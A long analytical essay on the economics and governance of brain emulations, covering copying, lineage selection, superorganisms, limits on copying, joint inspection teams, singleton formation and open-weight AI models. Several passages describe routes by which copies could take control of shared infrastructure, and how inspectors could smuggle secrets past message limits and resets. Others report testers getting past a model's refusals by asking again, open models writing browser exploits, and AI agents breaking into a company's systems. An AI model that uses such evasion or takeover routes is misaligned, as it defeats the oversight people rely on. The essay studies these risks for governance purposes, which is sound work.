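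Latecomers also have an advantage, because there are more of them to choose from. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of an early group of 36 people picked at random is about 2.1 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million latecomers is about 4.9. If each standard deviation adds 10 percent of the average person's output, the best latecomer produces 23 percent more than the best of the early group. The real difference would be smaller because sponsors would not pick the early group at random, but they could pick only from people willing to have their brains destroyed by an unproven procedure.

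Competition among developers would not necessarily widen the choice of lineages. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson predicted there that dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. But he expected profit-seeking projects to scan people mainly for their ability to earn high wages and stay sane as software. If twenty projects each scanned two such people, the market would begin with twenty owners and only forty lineages.

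### Whether delay makes it worse

Hanson concluded that delaying emulation would increase inequality. Computers would keep improving while politicians held up the work, so the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and able to run faster. He therefore preferred to speed up the research.

The cost figures support him if scanning does not get cheaper. If a scan today costs as much as running a copy for 11 years, then after computing costs had kept halving for 20 years, it would cost as much as running one for 11,700 years. If scanning became cheaper at the same rate as computing, the figure would still be 11 years, and delay would not increase this part of the early lineages' advantage.

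The effect also depends on what a government delays. Stopping all research on scanning would bring about the outcome Hanson feared, so his argument is a good one against doing that. It does not count against postponing only commercial copying until 10,000 people had been scanned, because no group of a few dozen could then take every job before the others arrived. At $4 billion each, those scans would cost $40 trillion, so a government would have to wait until scanning was far cheaper or settle for fewer people.

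### A small advantage, repeated

Even if thousands of people started level, competition could reduce their number. Take two lineages with equal numbers of copies, and suppose that in each round of copying one of them grows 5 percent more than the other. After n rounds, the ratio between them is

1.05^n

After 100 rounds, the faster lineage is about 131 times as large as the slower one and makes up more than 99 percent of their combined population. The outcome is very sensitive to the size of the advantage.

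| Advantage per round | Ratio after 100 rounds | Share of the faster lineage | Rounds needed to reach 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 73% | 462 |
| 2% | 7.2 | 88% | 233 |
| 5% | 131 | 99.2% | 95 |
| 10% | 13,781 | 99.99% | 49 |

At 25 years per generation, 100 rounds of selection would take humans 2,500 years. If employers decided every month which emulations to copy, 100 rounds would take a little over eight years. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that human society now changes too fast for natural selection to keep up, and that copying would let selection catch up. A copy also inherits everything, including skills and values, while a child inherits only part of what made a parent successful.

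The example assumes the same lineage has the advantage in every round. If a coin toss decided which one grew faster each time, then after 100 rounds the luckier lineage would typically have won eight to ten more rounds than the other and would make up only about 60 percent of the population. Selection depends on a lasting difference in ability or willingness to work, and in a changing economy the most useful abilities may change within 100 rounds.

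A dominant lineage that won its position by growing faster than its rivals could lose it the same way. A newcomer with one copy for every thousand of the leader's would catch up in 142 rounds if it grew 5 percent faster. Open competition might therefore replace the leading lineages from time to time without increasing their number.

### What would keep other lineages in business

Lineages can survive side by side if they are good at different things. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said that how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead depends partly on whether each competitor can adapt to a different niche. If one lineage is 5 percent better at law and another is 5 percent better at engineering, the first takes over law and the second takes over engineering. The number of surviving lineages then depends on how many trades reward different talents. A few hundred might survive, and in *The Age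 of Em* Hanson expects most emulations to descend from about that many people.

Limits on how much one mind can learn would not protect other lineages from competition. A surgeon may have no time to become a pilot, but her lineage can train one copy as a surgeon and another as a pilot. Hanson expects emulations to enter even trades in which none of them is trained, as long as the wage would repay the cost of learning and someone will lend the money for it. Other lineages would keep a trade only if they had an aptitude for it that competitors could not gain through training.

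Customers who want variety would offer better protection. Hanson conceded that a large family of copies would think too much alike for work that depends on creativity. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) lists structured disagreement as a feature of effective groups, and copies of one person would supply little of it. Suppose demand for variety reduces a lineage's 5 percent advantage by one percentage point for every five points of market share it gains above half. The advantage is gone at 75 percent, and the lineage's rivals keep the remaining quarter. Sameness is an asset in other work. Hanson thought that standardized contract lawyers could build a reputation more easily, since a client who had dealt with one would know what to expect from the rest.

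### Clans and their owners

A few lineages could fill most jobs, but they would have power only if their copies acted together. Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether the copies would do so.

Hanson calls a lineage a clan and thinks it would matter a great deal to its members. In *The Age of Em*, large clans tend to supply mass labour markets and smaller ones more often serve niches. In an earlier chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicts that clans will coordinate to advertise the abilities their members share. If a clan also pays for its members' training and takes part of their wages in return, it begins to look like a large company whose employees are all copies of one person.

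But a clan would compete with other groups for its members' loyalty. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson expects teams to combine members of several clans, and employers to copy the most successful teams whole. In his 2014 chapter, he predicts that emulations will base their identity more on their team than on their individual personality. If so, a lawyer might feel closer to the accountant copied with her than to a million other versions of herself. Copying whole teams would also preserve some variety, because a lineage that could not compete alone might survive as part of a successful team.

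Caplan doubts that clans would form. If emulations are as docile as he expects, he wrote on Econlib, they will join their human owners' teams rather than form their own. In another post there, he argued that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. Under those conditions, a lineage with a billion members might have no meetings, no money and no way of knowing its own size.

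If Caplan is right, power stays with the owners, so political power remains spread out in a market with many owners, even when the workers are nearly identical. Owners would have the least secure control over a lineage of able, ambitious people with some money of their own. Employers who avoided such a lineage would pass over some of the most productive workers, which would give an advantage to employers who hired them.

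### Why lineages that accept deletion might win

Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms above all. Their members accept deletion to serve shared aims, while emulations who care about their own survival would try to escape.

The advantage could start with short tasks. People's output falls when they are tired, bored or distracted, and they produce nothing while asleep. A superorganism saves a member's state when she is at her best, starts a fresh copy from it for each task and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For example, copies that work around the clock at one and a half times the average rate do 36 hours' worth of work a day, which is 4.5 times as much as an emulation working eight hours a day at the average rate would do on the same hardware.

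The superorganism can experiment with training on thousands of its copies and start each generation from the best of the last, so its gains can keep growing. It can also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, and delete the failures. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so few emulations who cared about themselves would volunteer. Some of the successful methods would work only on the lineage that had tested them. Leaks are therefore less likely to keep competitors level, because a rival can use stolen software but may get nothing from training methods designed for another lineage.

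Experiments on this scale are expensive, and a lineage could not earn the money back if its improved copies multiplied until their wage fell to subsistence. Patents might not prevent this, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than any software, so pirates would have an enormous incentive to steal the improved copies. Members of a lineage who share the same aims could limit their copying without needing a court to enforce the limit.

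In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country could forbid them, but its economy would grow more slowly than that of a country that allowed them. With economies doubling every few weeks, the permissive country would soon be much stronger, and others would have to drop their bans or submit. Shulman concludes that superorganisms will tend to predominate unless some form of global governance can control the competition. He calls such governance a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself.

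### Hanson's reply

In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that evolution and human history have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and that a team or a company shares more values than a nation does. He also doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things, and finding and correcting every difference could be very expensive.

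He also thought that relying on one template would slow innovation. Suppose an emulation trained in three jobs scores 80 in each, while specialists score 100 in their own job and 50 in the other two. The generalist has the best average, but an employer who can hire three specialists will never hire her. A lineage could solve this by keeping a separate branch for each job, but to fill 500 trades it would have to check the loyalty of 500 branches.

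Hanson argued that most of the gains are available through property, contracts and trade. Before copying itself, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live, and the copy will remember having agreed. Any society of emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop members of one lineage from robbing or enslaving members of another, and applying those rights within a lineage would cost little more.

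Retiring copies instead of deleting them works better for some of Shulman's advantages than for others. If copies can retire at a thousandth of normal speed, as Hanson suggests, a lineage that trained 1,000 copies and kept the best could retire the other 999 for the price of one more worker, so it could attract volunteers who did not want to die. But an employer who replaced the copy in a single job every hour would have 8,760 retirees after a year, costing nearly nine times as much as the worker doing the job. To get the full gain from fresh copies, the employer needs workers who will accept deletion, or a way to force it on those who change their minds.

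Someone might be willing to end after an hour's work and yet care nothing for the aims of her other copies, let alone be devoted to a superorganism. Shulman's argument about short tasks therefore shows that selection would favour people with an unusual attitude to death, but his case that it would favour people who act as a single body is weaker.

His argument is also about a kind of mind, not the number of lineages. A thousand superorganisms could compete with one another as fiercely as companies do. They would end up under one ruler only through a war, a treaty or a lead that others could not close.

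Hanson's argument also has gaps. His historical pattern comes from creatures that could not copy an adult mind or return it to an earlier state, so it may be a poor guide to emulations, which can. He does not explain who would enforce contracts if the police were emulations too. He also concedes that labour markets would have a "natural efficient scale of training", at which every worker in some range of tasks is a copy of the same highly trained emulation. He expects this to make coordination only a bit easier. That would hardly matter if the workers were gardeners, but if they maintained the software on which everyone else ran, a bit of coordination might be enough for them to take control.

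### From a few lineages to a single power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a singleton could still form after a multipolar outcome, in which no single agent takes over at first. A second technological leap, such as the step from emulations to more capable AI, might give one power a decisive lead that nobody had after the first. Organizations staffed by like-minded copies could grow larger before internal conflicts cancelled the benefits of size. Or the competing powers might unite by treaty.

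Rivals would have reasons to merge into one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom listed problems that a single authority could solve, including arms races and a rush into space that would use up common resources. Shulman adds that intense competition would force superorganisms to alter their own minds in ways that raised output but risked madness or changed values. He proposes joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty. They would work inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. To keep them from carrying secrets home, they would send only short public messages and return regularly to a saved state. Published software would in this case help rivals merge, although supporters of diffusion want it as a protection against monopoly.

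In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Shulman describes a faster route. A project that can run emulations more cheaply than it can hire engineers uses them to improve its own software. Let s be the researcher-years already spent on the design, h the amount of hardware and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

where e rises as s does. Suppose one holder has ten times the hardware of another, and the smaller one doubles its knowledge in the first year. If e rises in proportion to s, the larger holder doubles its knowledge ten times in that year and ends it 512 times as efficient as its rival. If e rises only with the square root of s, it ends the year 3.6 times as efficient. Hanson expected large improvements that were easy to find at first and then quickly became harder, which is closer to the second case.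 Nobody can measure this before emulations exist, but it probably matters more to the survival of rivals than anything about the psychology of copies.

The two men also disagreed about whether the leading project would stay united. Shulman thought it could scan thousands of experts who shared an ideology and copy them into millions with the same aims, forming a cartel more cohesive than any in history. Hanson replied that a company would choose people for their earning power, that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. In 1994 he had suggested that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a company, and that a government would choose people for loyalty. Shulman is more convincing about governments and Hanson about companies, so whether the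 project stays united depends largely on which kind of organization develops the technology first.

An open market would therefore probably not preserve a wide variety of people. The cost of scanning limits how many people are copied at the start, and once copies are cheap, selection could reduce that number further within a decade. Ownership could stay divided for much longer, provided that rivals start close together, returns to further research diminish and no government seizes the leading project. The likely result resembles the middle case in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which lies between a single ruler and a market of almost countless agents, and in which a small number of AI systems compete in a semi-stable balance. A few hundred lineages working for a few dozen owners would be much safer than one loyal lineage working for one owner. But a single technical advance or merger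 could end such a balance, and wide access at the beginning would do little to restore it.

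## Limits on copying and the power needed to enforce them

If open competition pushes wages towards subsistence and leaves a few lineages dominant, a government could respond by limiting how many copies anyone may run. But a copy can run secretly on any computer large enough to hold it. To enforce a limit, someone would need the power to find out what is running on other people's computers and stop it. Anyone with that power would be much like the ruler whom supporters of diffusion fear.

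This dilemma is real only if three conditions hold. The limit must cover the whole world, because a country that ignored it would outgrow the others. Enforcers must watch every computer that could run an emulation. They must also answer to a single party, because rivals can't share the job. How far each condition holds depends largely on the price of computing.

### Limits that need no inspectors

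Copying threatens elections as well as wages. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. In an earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the copies. A woman with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Hiding copies would not gain her lineage any extra votes, because hidden copies could not vote.

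A guaranteed income raises a similar problem. Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a programme promising emulations a minimum income while letting them copy freely would quickly go bankrupt, even with extremely rapid economic growth. If the budget doubled every year and the number of claimants doubled every month, each claimant's share would fall by a factor of 2,048 within a year. A government could avoid this by paying one income to each lineage, shared among all its copies.

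Shulman and Bostrom also mention a bond that anyone making a copy would post to cover the copy's needs. A bond covering five years of running costs, at $2.50 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, would be $25,000. At 5 percent interest, tying up that sum costs $1,250 a year, or about 63 cents for each hour worked. A bond would protect copies from sudden destitution but do little to keep wages up.

Votes and benefits are easy to ration because a copy must identify itself to claim them. A limit on copying meant to protect wages is harder to enforce because copies can work in secret, so someone has to search for them.

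### Bans, quotas and taxes

In the country from the earlier example, people earned $25 an hour before emulation, and a copy costs $2.50 an hour to run. A wage of $12.50 in that model allows eight workers for every one there was before. The government could keep the wage at that level with a quota, a tax or a minimum wage, or it could ban copies and keep the wage at $25.

| Measure | What the enforcer must observe | How people would evade it | Who bears the cost |
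|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copies | Whether a running emulation has a duplicate anywhere | Hidden copies, or copies run abroad | Clients, and people who wanted to be copied |
| Quota | How many copies run, and how fast | Unregistered copies, or permitted copies run faster | Clients, and anyone without a permit |
| Tax | Hours of emulated work | Unreported hours, or work moved to untaxed countries | Copies and their clients |
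| Minimum wage | Pay, hours and the rent charged for hardware | Hidden copies, or inflated rents | Clients, and copies that no one can afford to employ |

A ban on all emulation would be easier to check than a ban on copies, since any running emulation would break it. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay the technology until some country developed it. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to copy themselves in secret. They would have a strong motive, because the first smuggler to run a copy in this country would gain $22.50 an hour.

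Shulman and Bostrom defend quotas with a thought experiment. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps with permits. In the example, a permit to run one copy would be worth $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year, to its recipient. The enforcer would also have to measure speed. Hanson told io9 that running an emulation twice as fast would cost about twice as much in hardware, so a company with one permit could run its copy at ten times normal speed and get ten workers' output. The quota would therefore have to limit computing power instead of the number of minds.

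A tax of $10 on each hour of emulated work would also bring the wage to $12.50, but the $20,000 would go to the government. If cheaper hardware then halved the running cost to $1.25, a quota would still hold the wage at $12.50. Under the tax, the wage would fall to $11.25 and the workforce would grow from eight to eleven times its original size, though the wage could never fall below $10. A tax of 80 percent would start at the same $12.50 but set no minimum, because the wage would halve whenever the running cost did.

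Hanson argued that if voters forced politicians to act, taxing copies would be better than banning them. The economy would grow more slowly than with no tax but faster than with no emulations, which would leave money to compensate the people who lost out. The example supports his argument, since the $10 tax raises $140,000 a year for every human worker, each of whom has lost $25,000 in wages, while a ban raises nothing. A tax of only $1.25 would raise more, about $740,000 per human worker, because it would allow nearly 300 workers for each original one, but the wage would fall to $3.75. A government therefore has to choose between protecting wages and collecting the money to replace them. The lower tax also gives people much less reason to cheat.

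Hanson had doubts about his own proposal, because someone would have to identify the losers and political systems have often failed to find deals that leave everyone better off. He also thought especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise, because sharply segregated groups have rebelled more often. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. A $10 tax on a $12.50 wage, which takes 80 percent of a copy's earnings, is the kind of heavy tax he was warning about.

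### Whether a minimum wage would lead to slavery

Under a minimum wage of $12.50, the extra $10 an hour would nominally go to the copies that had jobs. But an employer who owned the hardware could pay a copy $12.50 and charge it the same amount for computing worth $2.50, so the enforcer would have to regulate hardware rents as well as wages.

Hanson raises a more serious objection in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, where he quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which was mainly a creation of the 16th century. Krugman reasoned that enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that serfdom had died out from lack of interest. Then gunpowder weakened the steppe nomads and opened the rich lands of Ukraine to settlement. Labour became scarce, and Russia's ruling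 class tried to keep the peasants from leaving.

Hanson considers emulations that cost $10 a year to create but earn a market wage of $100. An employer who secretly ran a slave would save $90 a year, and might get one by copying an ordinary emulation against her will. Finding the slave could require continually inspecting every object that might house a computer. Hanson thinks letting wages fall to near subsistence would be far more robust, because enslaving an emulation would then save an employer little.

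The incentive he describes is real, but it comes from the gap between the price of labour and the cost of running a copy. A quota would create the same gap, and a $90 tax would offer the same reward for hiding copies. Punishment could offset the reward only if it were very harsh. If inspectors found one hidden copy in a hundred each year, removing the profit would take a fine of about $9,000 per copy, 900 times the annual cost of running one. Hanson told io9 that enforcement might have to be draconian.

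His proposed remedy is less convincing than his account of the problem. One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that if the threat of torture makes emulations work harder, those willing to accept it will outcompete the rest even at subsistence wages. Another reader argued that an emulation is a slave, whatever it earns, if the owner of its hardware will delete it for not working. Caplan, on Econlib, expects a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves because he predicts that most humans, and so their legal systems, would not see them as human. If he is right, employers would not need to hide their slaves, and the law would matter more than wages.

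### How many computers someone would have to watch

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society of digital minds must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run one, including privately owned computers. They are as concerned about abuse as about economics, since someone could create, imprison or murder a mind entirely inside a machine.

Limits on copying would be manageable to enforce at first. While each emulation needed 20,000 chips, at most about 2,000 hidden emulations could run on the world's AI chips, nearly all in large data centres, so nobody would have to search homes. If the hardware needed for an emulation halved every two years, it would take only 20 chips after twenty years. The same number of chips worldwide could then run 2 million hidden emulations, many of them in ordinary offices. Enforcement would therefore become more intrusive just as copies became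 cheap enough to affect wages.

To limit the intrusion, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of everything else. Its code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

A reader on Overcoming Bias raised technical objections to universal inspection. Inspecting a computation disturbs it and may expose its owner's encryption keys. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program does. The owner might also use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so even an inspector with full access would see nothing useful.

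An authority could get around the theorem by allowing only approved programs on large machines, though the machines' owners would lose much of their freedom to write their own software. Encryption would be a smaller problem early on. If it multiplied the computing required by a thousand, running a hidden emulation would cost $40 million an hour at today's prices. Neither of these limits would last if computing became very cheap.

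Catching offenders might not be enough either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment don't deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group. Penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who made such minds.

### One country that refuses

Suppose every country but one freezes its stock of hardware. The holdout starts with 1 percent of the world's total and keeps doubling its share while the other 99 percent stays fixed. It draws level after n doublings, where

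2^n = 99, so n = log₂(99) ≈ 6.6

| Holdout's initial share | Doublings needed | Doubling every month | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 months | 20 months | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 months | 9.5 months | 3.2 years |

Monthly doubling roughly matches *The Age of Em*, while the yearly rate is only an assumption for comparison. If hardware doubles monthly, the other countries have less than seven months to bring the holdout into the agreement, and even a country with a thousandth of the hardware matters within a year. Yearly doubling gives them nearly seven years for negotiation, sanctions and changes of mind.

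Which case is closer to the truth depends on the supply of chips and electricity. One percent of the world's AI chips is about 400,000, which draw 280 megawatts at 700 watts each. To match everyone else, the holdout would need about 28 gigawatts, not counting cooling. If it doubled its capacity every month, it would have to install some 20 million chips and 14 gigawatts of power supply in the last month. Existing factories and power stations could not supply that much. As long as the holdout can't make its own advanced chips, the other countries can slow it down by refusing to sell it any, without inspecting its computers. They would lose this option if emulated engineers and robots learned to build chip factories quickly.

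The other countries could also lift their own limits in response. If they did so when the holdout reached 10 percent of the total, after about three and a half doublings, and then grew at the same rate, they would stay nine times as large as the holdout. A government that expected this response would have less reason to cheat, because its gains would be temporary. But if hardware doubled monthly, the others would have only about three and a half months to notice and agree on a response, and carrying out the threat would end the limit for everyone.

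Limits on copying could hold without a world government. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If defence were easy, countries that restricted copying could survive next to a much larger country that didn't. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster if the larger country had given up everything that makes life worth living, because it would take resources that others could have put to better use.

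### Joint inspection teams

States that don't trust one another could check compliance with a limit on copying by using the joint inspection teams Shulman proposed. Each state contributes copies it trusts, and all the team's members watch the same sensory feeds. Each member has its own way to alert the outside world, so one state's copies can't suppress another's alarm.

The message limits and regular resets to a saved state are meant to prevent spying, but neither is certain to work. At ten bits a day, a team could send out fewer than 500 characters of text in a year. It could still smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days, which is why the resets matter. Even the resets might fail if an inspector had orders from the start about which part of a secret to send on which date.

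Short messages also have a drawback, because an inspector could use one to report a violation but could hardly include the evidence. The accused could then call the report a lie, and someone would have to decide whom to believe.

Having several inspectors helps if their failures are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of missing or concealing a violation, the chance that three all do so is 0.1 percent. But a flaw in the program they all work inside could cause all three to fail at once.

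Bostrom and Shulman also consider "treaty bots", artificial minds that two rivals would trust to enforce an agreement. The rivals could build one together, but the less skilled side might miss a trap the other had hidden in it. The less skilled side could instead build it alone and let the other inspect it, if it could build a good enough one. Emulated inspectors partly avoid this problem, since each state sends people it has tested itself. But a state that can't make or run emulations has nobody to send. Joint inspection would work best if several states already had the technology, so the technology may have to spread somewhat before the treaty.

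Human inspectors would have to do most of the early work because there would be too few chips to run enough emulated ones. A hidden emulation could run on 20,000 chips, and posting a team of three at every site with that many would take 6,000 emulated inspectors, three times as many as the world's AI chips could run.

### From inspection to a singleton

Shulman suggests that states could expand these teams until they observed and tested every citizen for treaty violations. This would in effect unite many superorganisms into a global singleton. He presents this as a remedy for the competition that would otherwise push each group to make risky changes to its own minds.

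Bostrom's 2004 paper explains why voluntary restraint wouldn't be enough. Some people would copy themselves without limit and give up leisure, love and play if that helped them multiply. If they began as one in a million and their numbers grew 5 percent faster than everyone else's in each round of copying, they would be as numerous as everyone else after 283 rounds, or less than 24 years with monthly rounds. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population, or to stop new ones from appearing without freezing society. He preferred to change the conditions so that ordinary human pursuits were no longer a disadvantage.

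A tax could cancel the faster-growing groups' 5 percent advantage without forbidding anything. But it would have to apply everywhere those groups could go, so it would still require coordination. A treaty among states might be enough if they could detect cheating early and respond in time. The case for a single authority is much stronger if growth is too fast for states to respond.

Shulman acknowledges that superorganisms would make any singleton easier to form, including one with objectionable values. The inspectors who check for illegal copies could also check for illegal opinions. Caplan's guess of a 25 percent chance that a world government would become a lasting tyranny is crude, but the design of the inspection teams gives no clear reason to think it too high. Limiting the teams to reporting violations would help, because each member state would then decide whether to act, and the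 teams would not have the power to shut down computers, which they could use as a weapon. With monthly doubling, though, governments might feel they had no time to wait for a vote.

Mistakes could also become permanent. Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* that a state with a ruinous economic system may be overtaken by its competitors, but a singleton would have no competitors to overtake it. In the example, a quota that held the wage at $12.50 would keep output at four times its original level instead of the possible hundred. If only one country set such a quota, it would see its neighbours grow rich and might drop it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A treaty could lapse unless its members renewed it, but inspectors who were repeatedly reset to an old saved state would need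 new instructions after every change, and whoever wrote those instructions would have great influence.

The choice of inspectors worries me more than either of these. If two governments set up the system and each picks its own copies as inspectors, the inspectors will raise the alarm when one government cheats the other, but none of them will have a reason to do so when both cheat their citizens. Opposition parties, courts, countries that join later and the emulations under inspection would all need their own representatives on the team. Bostrom and Shulman would permit autonomous security and military forces only under the joint supervision of several groups in society. That condition is sensible, but governments would have to accept it before they had such forces, because afterwards they would no longer need to agree.

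### Open software and restricted scans

A middle course would be to publish the emulation software but restrict access to individual scans and the right to copy them. Publication would help rivals get started and show outside experts what a running emulation looks like, which inspectors need to know. The risks from insecure computers and from giving AI developers useful findings would remain.

Scans would be fairly easy to restrict while making one costs billions of dollars and requires thousands of microscopes. Officials could license the few plants able to make them and require the scanned person's consent for every copy. A custodian with everyone's scans could misuse them, so several independent bodies should hold the keys. If starting a copy required three of five keys, and each keyholder had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt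 would be about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian. The chance of having too few honest keyholders to start a lawful copy would also be about 0.9 percent.

These rules would protect people who don't want others to copy them, but they would do much less to protect wages. Hanson told io9 that some emulations would offer themselves as "open source ems", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. Copies of one capable volunteer could fill every job in a trade. To prevent this, a government would have to ban people from giving away their own scans, and after a single leak it would have to search for copies wherever they might run.

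Limiting the number of copies would depend on controlling hardware. As long as an emulation needs thousands of chips, the authorities could license large data centres and let several parties inspect them, without anyone gaining the power to search every computer. Licensing would become less effective as emulations came to fit on smaller machines. The government would then have to extend inspection to private offices or accept unlimited copying and support people's incomes through taxes on land and other assets that are hard to hide.

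## The comparison with open-weight AI models

AI companies decide whether to publish each new model, and nobody has yet had to make the similar decision about emulation software or a person's scan. A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Several years of these releases have produced some evidence about who gains power when a valuable file becomes public. That evidence applies to emulation only where a scan or emulation software would behave like a file of weights.

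### What a developer gives up

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without sending the developer any data. They can shrink it to fit cheaper hardware or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this spreads power, because people other than the developer then decide what the model may do. A hospital can run the model on patient records that it could not send to an outside company. Researchers can study the model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas companies regularly retire the models they host.

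However, the developer can no longer restrict use after releasing the weights. With a closed model, it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a release cannot be undone. If the developer publishes a safer version, malicious users will keep the old one, and they can fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Releasing the weights only to approved people may not help for long. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

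Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected openness to make it less likely that a small group would monopolize AI, because the leader's advantage shrinks when all developers have the same algorithms. But he also expected closer competition to make it harder for the leader to pause for safety work. If making a system safe took six months of extra work after everything else was finished, a team that did the work might lose its lead to a less careful one.

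### What has changed since 2017

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at the largest AI companies regularly published their work and sometimes their code. The leading American companies have since kept the weights of their best models private. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the strongest open models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

Models have also become more dangerous. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, but that existing ones had arguably not reached that point. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically. By October 2026, an open model called GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research. The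 model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Researchers found this in a test, which doesn't show how many criminals have done the same.

The refusals that developers train into open models seem to offer little protection. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused to help with an attack, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with attacks without refusing.

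The US government has so far monitored open-weight models rather than restricting them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed 332 public comments, and its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. The agency recommended that officials track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and warned that proof of a model's dangers might come only after its release. The White House has since set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The framework reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

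People in the industry disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more engineering expertise than a hospital does.

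### How far open models lag behind

In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of statistical resamples of the test scores. When Epoch AI instead required a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

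In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the frontier in general ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

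Despite that result, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two of these had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI did not claim that open models would repeat them on the same schedule. In its newest figure, from October 2026, Epoch AI puts open models six to seven months behind in attack skills. The two organizations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap has widened again.

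By the earlier lead-time formula, a four-month lead gives the leader 1.26 times its rival's capacity if capacity doubles yearly and 16 times if it doubles monthly. An AI company a few months behind can still win customers, but a government equally far behind in emulation might be in serious danger.

### Who has gained from openness

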